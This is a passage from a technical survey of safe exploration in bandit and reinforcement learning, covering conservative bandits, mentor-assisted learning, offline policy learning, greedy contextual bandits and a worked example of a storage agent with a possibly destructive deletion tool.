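Often nobody knows which actions to forbid, but there is a default that works tolerably well. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If $a_0$ is the default action and α the share the company can afford to lose, the agent must satisfy

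$$\sum_{s\le t}u_s(a_s)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{s\le t}u_s(a_0)\quad\text{for every round } t.$$

The agent can satisfy this constraint by playing the default until it has built up enough surplus reward to cover a bad trial. If the default gives a reward of 0.5 per round and α is 10%, the agent has to average at least 0.45. Each round of the default adds 0.05 to the surplus, and a trial with zero reward subtracts 0.45, so nine rounds of the default offset one such trial.

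Conservative UCB, the paper's main algorithm, works out which action UCB would choose and makes a cautious estimate of the budget that would be left. If the estimate is negative, it plays the default instead. With $K$ alternatives whose average payoffs stay fixed, and a default that earns $\mu_0$ on average, its regret is of order

$$\sqrt{KTL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is what UCB would have without the constraint, and the second is the price of safety. For ten alternatives, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, $L$ is about 97. Ignoring constants, the first term is then about 31,000. The second is about 19,000 if the company can afford to lose 10%, and 193,000 if it can afford to lose only 1%. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid a price of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in the worst case.

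The regret guarantee is much weaker when payoffs can change arbitrarily. Wu and colleagues' method for this case runs Exp3-IX whenever the budget allows, and it always satisfies the constraint if the default's payoff is fixed. But the extra term in its regret bound grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. In the same example, with a 10% allowance, that term is about 510 million, so the bound is useless for a run of a million rounds. They couldn't tell whether the problem is that hard or whether their algorithm or analysis could be improved.

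These theorems concern external regret. They also cover swap regret for a replacement rule fixed in advance, as in the tests of language models, but only if average payoffs don't change. The method would probably extend to swap regret if a no-swap-regret algorithm replaced Exp3-IX, since each round in which the method must play the default adds at most 1 to swap regret, but the paper doesn't prove this.

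A budget gives little protection against irreversible harm. After nine uneventful rounds, the budget would allow a trial of the deletion tool, because the calculation assumes that the trial can lose no more than one round's reward. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that if actions have lasting effects, no algorithm can guarantee that it will never fall behind the baseline. Returning to the default may not rebuild the budget, because the agent may have reached a state in which the default also does badly.

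### Asking for help

People usually learn about irreversible dangers from others, and in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent's payoff in each round is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. An agent that is 99.999% safe in each round has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds. Because a low average risk per round is not enough, the agent's overall chance has to approach the mentor's.

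In general, the agent cannot avoid catastrophe unless it keeps asking the mentor for advice. The possible situations may fall into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess may be only slightly dangerous, but many of them together make catastrophe nearly certain, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

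The positive result needs two main assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. It must also allow what the paper calls local generalization, meaning that advice from one situation is almost as good in a similar one. Formally, if $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$ and $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ is safe there,

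$$\bigl|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\bigr|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The 2025 paper describes a general version of the algorithm:

1. The agent predicts the mentor's action, using a learner that it trains on the answers to occasional random questions.
2. It looks for an earlier situation, within a distance ε of the current one, in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action.
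3. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks, and does what the mentor does.

Random questions keep the number of wrong predictions low, and the distance check limits the added risk from each one to $Lε$. If situations have $n$ numerical features, the paper sets ε to $T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Leaving out the other factors, the agent makes about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes, and the total added risk is of order

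$$T^{1/(2n+2)}\times T^{-1/(n+1)}=T^{-1/(2n+2)},$$

which tends to zero as the run gets longer.

The 2025 paper's main theorem extends this to ordinary rewards in environments where some actions can't be undone. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is nearly $T$, as it should be. Regret and the number of questions the agent asks are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the agent's reward per round approaches the mentor's while questions become rarer. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

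The agent's questions become rarer very slowly. Ignoring constants, it would ask in about 3% of a million rounds if situations had one feature, 53% if they had ten and 93% if they had a hundred. The theorem also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. The paper acknowledges that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem in machine learning.

Both papers measure regret against the mentor rather than swap regret. If the mentor always took the best available action, a learner that did nearly as well in the same situations would also have low swap regret. But a learner can match a mentor by copying its consistent mistakes, and its swap regret can then be high.

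Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor act when it expects to learn a lot from watching and otherwise maximises reward according to its current beliefs. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and it hands over control less and less often. They tested it on a simulated grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random, and Mentee did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor's actions, but it can still enter a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief.

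### Simulations and logs

An agent can also explore in a simulator, where its mistakes do no harm. If every utility in the simulator is within η of the real one, the gain from any replacement is off by at most 2η per round. An agent with no swap regret in the simulator then has swap regret of at most 2η per round on the same tasks in reality. With η = 0.05, that is up to 100,000 over a million rounds, and more practice in the simulator won't reduce this bound. A danger that the simulator leaves out is a bigger worry, because the agent will learn that the dangerous action is safe. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations once deployed.

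Logs of past decisions are realistic, but they contain nothing about actions that nobody took. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, studied this problem in a service that keeps adding new items. They used a million real ratings to build a simulated film service, with 800 films available to the old recommendation policy and 200 new ones. Each method learned from 500,000 logged recommendations, and its new policy had to perform at least 95% as well as the old one. They repeated this 30 times for each of seven old policies, which ranged from worse than random to nearly optimal.

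Two conventional methods, which predict the value of new films from their features, often broke the safety rule. Kiyohara and colleagues' method, Safe OPG, allows only policies whose value is above the threshold with high confidence. It never broke the rule, but it hardly ever chose a new film, even when the old policy was much worse than random.

This happens because the estimate uses importance weighting. New films never appear in the log, so they add nothing to the estimate, as if they were worthless. (The audit of pricing algorithms assumed the opposite about untried prices, because the danger there was missing a better price.) A policy that copies the old one 95% of the time and recommends new films otherwise is therefore estimated to have only 95% of the old policy's value. It can't recommend new films more often unless it also chooses better among the old films than the old policy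 did.

A second method, DEPSUE, releases several policies in turn. If the early ones beat the threshold, later ones can use the surplus to try more new items, much as a conservative bandit spends its budget. Kiyohara and colleagues tested it on a task of choosing labels for documents, with 8,000 old labels and 2,000 new ones. Values in the table are relative to the old policy, and "unsafe" counts the runs that broke the rule, out of 30:

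| Method | Poor old policy: unsafe | Value | New labels | Near-optimal old policy: unsafe | Value | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 30 | 0.84 | 17% | 30 | 0.56 | 13% |
| Conventional, cautious estimates | 30 | 0.84 | 28% | 30 | 0.59 | 30% |
| Old policy, with 5% random new labels | 0 | 0.99 | 5% | 0 | 0.98 | 5% |
| DEPSUE, one release | 0 | 1.09 | 9% | 0 | 1.04 | 1% |
| DEPSUE, five releases | 0 | 1.03 | 11% | 2 | 0.97 | 2% |

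More releases led to more new labels but a lower value. DEPSUE did well when the old policy was poor, because there was plenty of surplus to use for exploration. When the old policy was nearly optimal, mixing in 5% of random new labels beat five releases of DEPSUE on both value and novelty. Two DEPSUE runs in that setting also violated the constraint, which is within the failure rate the method allows, although the paper describes the constraint as perfectly satisfied.

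"Safe" here means that average reward stays above a threshold. This is reasonable for films, but the average could stay above the threshold despite a single disastrous action. The study doesn't measure regret of either kind.

### Relying on differences among users

The greedy algorithm of Raghavan and colleagues learned from differences among users instead of exploring. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) showed when this works for two actions whose payoffs are linear functions of a user's features. Users must arrive at random from a fixed distribution that satisfies covariate diversity. This means that however we split users by the sign of a weighted sum of their features, the features vary in every direction within each group. Both actions then keep getting informative trials, whatever the agent currently believes. With one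 more technical condition, regret grows only as log T, the best possible rate.

The result can fail with three actions. Suppose users have a single feature $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that action A gives reward $x$ and B gives $-x$. Each is better for half the users, so the agent keeps using both. If a few unlucky trials lead the agent to estimate that C gives reward 0 for everyone, then A or B looks better for practically every user, and the agent never tries C again. If C's true reward is $2x$, using it whenever $x$ is positive would have raised the average reward per user by 0.25, so the agent's regret grows in proportion to $T$.

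Covariate diversity also fails if one action can be better than another by the same amount for every user, as in an ordinary bandit problem, because differences between users then give no information about that amount. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts without exploring, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and switches to a standard bandit algorithm if they aren't.

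There is encouraging evidence that greedy learning often works in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) offers an explanation for linear problems. If users' features vary slightly at random, the data a greedy algorithm collects is enough to simulate a run of any other algorithm.

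Bastani and colleagues compare each choice with the best action for that particular user. No replacement rule fixed in advance can do better on average than that best action, so their bound covers swap regret as well as external regret. But the bound doesn't make the agent safe, because a greedy agent will use a destructive tool as soon as that tool looks best.

### Three tools, one of them possibly destructive

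Suppose an agent frees up storage for a company, and in each of a million tasks it can compress files, archive them or delete duplicates. Deleting might free the most space, but it might also destroy the only copy of something important, and nobody knows how often this would happen.

Suppose the company forbids deletion. The earlier bound for Exp3 without uniform play limits the agent's external regret between the other two tools to about 1,665. With two actions, swap regret is at most twice that, or about 3,330 (0.0033 per task). If compressing and archiving are harmless and the block works, the agent destroys nothing. But if archiving earns 0.7 on average and deleting would have earned 0.9, the company gives up 200,000 in reward over the run, and the agent's regret doesn't include this loss.

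The company could allow deletion when a backup exists. If backups cover 40% of tasks, this could recover up to 80,000 of the lost 200,000. Gaillard and colleagues' algorithm would have a swap regret of about 5,200 against the permitted tools, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Now suppose the company allows all three tools but has an administrator whom the agent can ask. If two features describe each task, the formulas of Plaut and colleagues give about 100,000 questions and an added risk of catastrophe of 0.1 over the whole run. These figures leave out several factors. One of them, log T, is about 14, which alone would raise the bound on the added risk above 1, so the theorem gives no definite guarantee for a run of this length. It does guarantee that in long enough runs the agent will be nearly as safe as the administrator and will seldom need to ask.

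An agent that is as safe as the administrator may not be very safe. If she destroys important data once in ten million tasks, she has about a 10% chance of doing so over a million tasks. The agent also copies her habits. If she always archives files when compressing them would earn 0.1 more per task, an agent that imitates her perfectly for a million tasks has no regret against her but a swap regret of 100,000.

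The company could also combine the two remedies, letting the agent choose freely between compressing and archiving but requiring the administrator's approval for each deletion. Even an experienced agent would still have to ask every time, and its safety would depend on her recognising dangerous requests, which is harder than avoiding dangerous actions herself. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never take some dangerous series of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and for the same reason may not see the danger when an agent proposes it.
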